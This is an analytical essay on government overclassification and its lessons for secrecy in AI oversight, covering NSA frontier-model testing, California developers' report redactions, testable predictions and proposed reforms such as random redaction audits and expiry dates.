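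*A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (Lin, 2014) proposes charging offices for each word they classify. Lin, chief scientist of the National Research Council's Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, argued that people overuse classification because it costs them no money. In his example, an office would be charged 12,250 points for a document with 450 words of Secret text at 5 points a word and 200 words of Top Secret text at 50 points a word. The points would be converted into dollars. Each office would get a budget for producing secrets and could keep some or all of what it didn't spend. It could also earn credit toward new secrets by declassifying old ones.

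Unlike an audit, charging offices for each word they classify wouldn't require anyone to second-guess a specialist about a particular document. But a vital secret would cost as much per word as a trivial one, and an office short of money might leave something dangerous unclassified.

### Motives other than fear

The incentive model treats secrecy as self-protection. But *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (Goitein, 2023) lists eight incentives to classify, and several have little to do with fear of punishment.

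Habit and haste are probably the most ordinary reasons for overclassification. Former officials in the defense secretary's office admitted that, under heavy time pressure, they had classified virtually everything they wrote before a decision was made. Stamping a document is quicker than reading it carefully enough to decide that it doesn't need protection.

Secrecy also confers status. A retired intelligence official told a journalist that unclassified papers went to the bottom of the pile and their authors' reputations suffered. Goitein and Shapiro repeated a story about a general who read only documents marked Top Secret.

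Agencies also use secrecy against one another, which fits Moynihan's view of secrets as assets. According to former intelligence officers, the CIA raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center, which existed to share such information, couldn't see it.

Officials may also want to get something done before anyone objects. In a memo on the Martin Luther King wiretap, an FBI official worried that the Attorney General might reprimand King over the material, and that the FBI would then probably stop getting it. J. Edgar Hoover wrote on the memo that the Attorney General did not need a copy.

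Officials sometimes classify information only to avoid embarrassment. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In the 1950s the government classified photographs showing that it had turned military cargo planes into plush passenger aircraft. A congressman who wrote to ask about the planes found that someone had stamped his letter Secret.

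These motives make secrecy attractive to officials even when release carries no risk for them. They are also hard to police. The classification order forbids classifying information to hide a mistake, but as Goitein and Shapiro pointed out, an official who can name any security reason, even a weak one, can deny that hiding the mistake was the purpose.

Insiders disagree about which motive matters most. Rodney McDaniel, the Reagan official, attributed as much as 90 percent of classification to turf. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, thought the main concern was embarrassment. Both were giving impressions, and they can't both be right about the government as a whole. Lin added that many insiders accept such criticism of every office except their own.

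Lin cited work by Steven Aftergood showing that agencies also sometimes release information to reassure supporters, answer critics or correct the record. The Energy Department's 1995 review, for example, led it to publish a complete list of American nuclear tests. The incentive model leaves out both what an official might gain from secrecy and what an agency might gain from openness.

### Explanations that don't rely on incentives

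Even an official with nothing to fear or gain might classify too much because the rules are so broad. Goitein gave broad discretion as much weight as bad incentives. In several years, officials classified more new secrets for 25 years than for ten years or less, although ten years is supposed to be the default. Fear could explain this, but so could an order that never defines how sensitive information must be to need the longer term.

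Most people who mark documents are following a guide. Engineers who look up the same sonar range will all mark it Secret, however nervous they are. The incentive model applies mainly to the officials who write the guides, and to staff when a guide is vague.

The explanation most favorable to officials is that they don't know how much harm a release would do. If an adversary could use the invented memo to do $10 million of damage instead of $1 million, the expected cost of releasing it would be $1,000, and classifying it would have been right. Nobody can estimate such figures well, so some of what critics call overclassification is reasonable caution about rare disasters. This defense is hard to extend to every case, since the Air Force once marked Secret a page that contained only an insulting quotation about counterespionage officers from a published spy novel.

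People often blame a "culture of secrecy" instead. When a 2008 study concluded that agency cultures discouraged information sharing, the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Reform and Classification Policy* objected that this was "a restatement of the problem, not an explanation of it". The incentive model at least explains why such a culture would survive a change of staff. But habits can also outlast the rules that created them. The National Security Agency (NSA) was still using a marking that President Clinton had abolished more than a year earlier.

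The explanations are compatible. Broad rules let people choose whether to classify, incentives push them toward secrecy, and others following classification guides then repeat their decisions thousands of times. The likelihood that AI oversight will follow the same pattern depends on how many of these conditions are present.

### Where the AI cases fit

| Case | Who designates | Who pays for a needless secret | Who pays for a harmful release | Who reviews | When secrecy ends |
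|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified documents | Officials and contractors | The public and other agencies | The official and the country | The appeals panel or a court, if someone asks | Usually 10 to 25 years on paper, often later |
| Control labels | Government staff and contractors | The public | The person who released it and anyone it exposes | Records staff or a court, if someone asks | No general limit |
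| Chemical companies' claims since 2016 | The company | Workers, neighbors and researchers | The company | The EPA, for most chemical names and a sample of other claims | Ten years unless renewed, with exceptions |
| Government AI tests | The NSA and other agencies | Smaller developers, customers and researchers | Officials and the targets of any attack | No outside reviewer under the AI order; a court, if someone sues | No date in the AI order; the usual limits for anything classified |
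| AI developers' redactions in California | The developer | Researchers and the public | The developer and, for dangerous details, the public | Nobody routinely; the state can sue | No limit |

A government tester is in a similar position to the official with the memo. If the NSA publishes a test result and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, investigators could trace the decision to publish to a few people. But hardly anyone will connect a hospital's purchase of an unsafe model with a test result the agency withheld.

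The agency also has few outside checks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu pointed out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process is responsible for noticing if the standard is badly designed.

The company redactor is more like a chemical manufacturer. An employee who publishes a valuable training method may get into trouble, but the company also loses the advantage the method gave it, so protecting employees from blame would do little to reduce redactions. Redacting also takes little effort, since California requires only a short description and justification of each redaction.

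If a developer's report reveals a technique that helps someone attack a power grid, most of the damage falls on people outside the company. The developer may therefore guard commercially valuable details too closely and dangerous ones not closely enough.

### The case for expecting a repeat

The penalties are at least as lopsided as in the older cases. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are among the worst things an official could imagine helping with. The benefits of publishing a test score are small and spread across many people, so even a very low chance of blame can outweigh those benefits for the official.

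The rules are also vague. The government shares its assessments "as appropriate", and California lets developers cut whatever is "necessary" to protect trade secrets or security. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticized the order for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress and giving the Government Accountability Office (GAO) no role. She compared it unfavorably with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria. Protect Democracy has since filed a freedom of information request for the framework, so Hickok went too far in suggesting that nobody could use such requests to seek the criteria or results. The request has produced no documents so far, only a list of what officials withheld.

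The program may grow, since the NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to a senior official quoted in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. More models would mean more test reports, more staff to write them and more documents that repeat the same classified facts.

Companies have a commercial motive for secrecy that government officials lack, and they also control which results go into a report. A selective release can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. In the late 1980s, the U.S. government released parts of a CIA report stating that military officers in El Salvador had promised to punish human rights abuses. It kept secret the conclusion that the Salvadoran government was "incapable of undertaking a real crackdown on the death ...", according to Goitein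 and Shapiro. A safety report that includes a developer's good test results and leaves out a bad one would mislead in the same way.

### The case against

AI developers often gain from publishing. A credible safety report can reassure customers and regulators, and Anthropic has disclosed embarrassing failures that no law required it to reveal. A chemical company gets much less credit for naming an ingredient. But developers gain most from publishing good news, so this motive makes them publish more, though not necessarily more balanced information.

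Very few people make the decisions about government AI tests. Cutting the number of original classifiers achieved little elsewhere because millions of other people could copy their decisions into new documents. A small testing program has fewer people who can do that, and a single decision by the NSA's director, sensible or not, could settle how the agency treats every test score.

Some AI secrets may also need more protection than they get. Hathaway (2021) argued in a law review article that the classification system fails to protect much of the information most worth protecting. Even Senator Budd, who wanted the government's AI testing center to resume publishing, warned in the letter that adversaries might steal American technology (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A report can reveal too little about a model's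 behavior while the company guards the model itself too loosely. The company could tighten that security without redacting anything more about the model's behavior.

The most interesting argument that AI oversight won't repeat this pattern is that technical secrets don't last. If facts about AI systems become obsolete or leak within a year or two, keeping them secret needlessly will do less lasting harm than secrecy about events such as the 1961 war in Laos.

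### How long technical secrets last

A Pentagon task force considered this question in 1970. Frederick Seitz chaired it, and its members included Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised the government not to count on keeping vital information secret for more than one year (Defense Science Board, 1970). It expected rivals to discover the information independently, steal it or learn it in some other way.

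The history of nuclear weapons partly supported their view. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried hard to protect their technical secrets, but Britain and China still developed hydrogen bombs without much delay. The members also thought that secrecy slowed American research. They credited the 1946 release of wartime work with greatly increasing the American lead in computers and microwave electronics, and doubted that transistors would have developed as well in secret.

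They wanted most research and early development to be open, and thought classification made more sense for detailed designs and manufacturing techniques, when a weapon was close to production. Whoever classified something would have to write a meaningful justification and set a time limit, generally between one and five years. Under the rules at the time, much Top Secret technical information took 12 years to become public.

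The task force made exceptions for war plans, intelligence sources and major weaknesses in working systems, especially weaknesses not yet fixed. But it warned that secrecy about a weakness must not stop people from recognizing or repairing it. The classified study of the Army's leaking chemical masks later illustrated that danger.

The members said their one-to-five-year estimate was a guess. They did not track a sample of secrets to see when each got out, and some of them would have preferred to abolish nearly all secrecy. They were also thinking mostly about the Soviet Union, and a criminal gang might take twenty years to learn a secret that a superpower can discover in one.

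Fixed limits have critics too. A history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists quotes the view that the limits in earlier executive orders were "artificial" and "substituted for judgment". President Reagan's order removed them, but officials then left the declassification date off nearly all newly classified documents, which suggests they may not have been judging each case carefully.

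The estimate seems about right for some facts about AI and badly wrong for others. A model's test score loses most of its sensitivity once better models are on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses separately in 2026, which is the kind of independent discovery the task force expected to defeat secrecy. But instructions for making a dangerous virus are still harmful after the model that produced them becomes obsolete.

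Delay also does more damage when information ages quickly. A historian can still use a document about Laos after 60 years, but a hospital choosing an AI model needs the test results before it buys. An official who withheld them for only 18 months could make them useless for that decision. Short-lived secrets therefore keep the archive smaller but do little for people who need to check an AI system now.

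### Predictions that could turn out wrong

The incentive model is only worth applying to AI if it leads to claims that evidence could contradict.

| If this condition holds | The incentive model predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the testing agencies reviews what they withhold | Most of the seven-page framework stays closed through 2027, even after the first models it covered are out of date | Officials publish most of it without a court order or a new law |
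| The testing program grows and more staff mark documents | The number of classified documents grows faster than the number of models tested | The number of documents per model stays level or falls |
| No regulator reads the full reports of developers in California | A random sample has a larger share of unjustified redactions than the reports METR was invited to read | The share is the same or smaller |
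| A regulator starts asking developers to justify redactions | Developers withdraw many of them as soon as it asks | Developers defend nearly all of them, and independent reviewers agree |
| Developers bear only part of the harm from a dangerous disclosure | They guard commercial details more consistently than dangerous ones | Reviewers find that developers guard dangerous details at least as well |

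The first prediction is the easiest to check, but confirming it would be weak evidence because the framework may contain real secrets. The fourth would be more informative. Chemical companies dropped nearly all the confidentiality claims that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) challenged before 2016, but the agency had picked doubtful ones. A regulator could avoid that bias by challenging AI redactions chosen at random.

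Checking the second prediction requires figures that nobody publishes, and the government has stopped counting classification decisions. The testing agencies could easily count their own documents while the program is small.

Unlike these results, an experiment could show whether fear or vague rules did more to cause the secrecy. One group of testers would receive a precise list of what to withhold, and another would keep the vague rules but get protection for releasing information in good faith. Reviewers who didn't know which group had marked a document would then judge the markings. If only the precise list helped, vague rules would be the better explanation. But a small program may not have enough testers to give a clear answer.

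### Which reforms suit which secrets

The 2016 chemical rules are the closest match for handling company redactions. For AI, a developer would send a regulator the full text with a reason for each redaction, and the regulator would check a random sample. The EPA has denied many confidentiality claims, which suggests that such checks can catch many unjustified redactions. New York's new AI office may be able to start something similar under its existing powers.

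The comparison is imperfect because chemical names are unusually easy to check. The EPA could see that another manufacturer had already reported the same substance openly. To judge whether a paragraph on training methods is a trade secret, a regulator would have to know what rival developers know. It would also need enough staff to avoid a backlog like the EPA's.

**Expiry dates for redactions and test scores.** Deadlines led agencies to open hundreds of millions of pages in the 1990s, at least until the agencies learned to postpone the deadlines. The ten-year limit on confidentiality claims about chemicals is too long for most facts about AI, and it's too soon to know how well it works. The one to five years that the Defense Science Board proposed would suit test scores better. Some secrets could instead expire when a model is released or a software flaw is repaired. Details that would help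 someone make a biological weapon should not expire automatically, but they should still be reviewed occasionally.

**Independent reviewers for the government framework.** The Kennedy assassination board and the classification appeals panel both released documents that agencies wanted to keep closed. Reviewers with the same power to overrule agencies could separate the framework's security arrangements from its ordinary procedures. They should keep nearly all the test questions secret. The existing appeals panel is too slow for this, because the framework could change several times before the panel reached it. A board with its own full-time staff, like the Kennedy one, would be excessive, because the 30 records now in dispute total 60 pages and a few reviewers with clearances could read them in an afternoon.

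A classification guide for government AI testers could offer them unclassified wording, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's guide does for its staff. It might let testers say that a model can break into a well-defended network but not which task demonstrated it. Such a guide would be easiest to adopt now, before hundreds of documents repeat a bad early classification decision. Nobody has shown that these guides reduce total secrecy, and they wouldn't limit what companies redact.

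Other proposals have no comparable record. The Federation of American Scientists article suggested that federally funded research centers check the government's tests, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centers don't depend on AI developers for money, but the ones the article proposes using are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A center might find that a test was badly designed and still be reluctant to embarrass the agency that ran it.

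Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would be simpler and wouldn't reveal any test questions. Giving the GAO a role would also make sense. It can't order agencies to release anything, but its audits of control labels found that some agencies used labels they had never defined. It could start by checking whether the partner criteria exist in writing.
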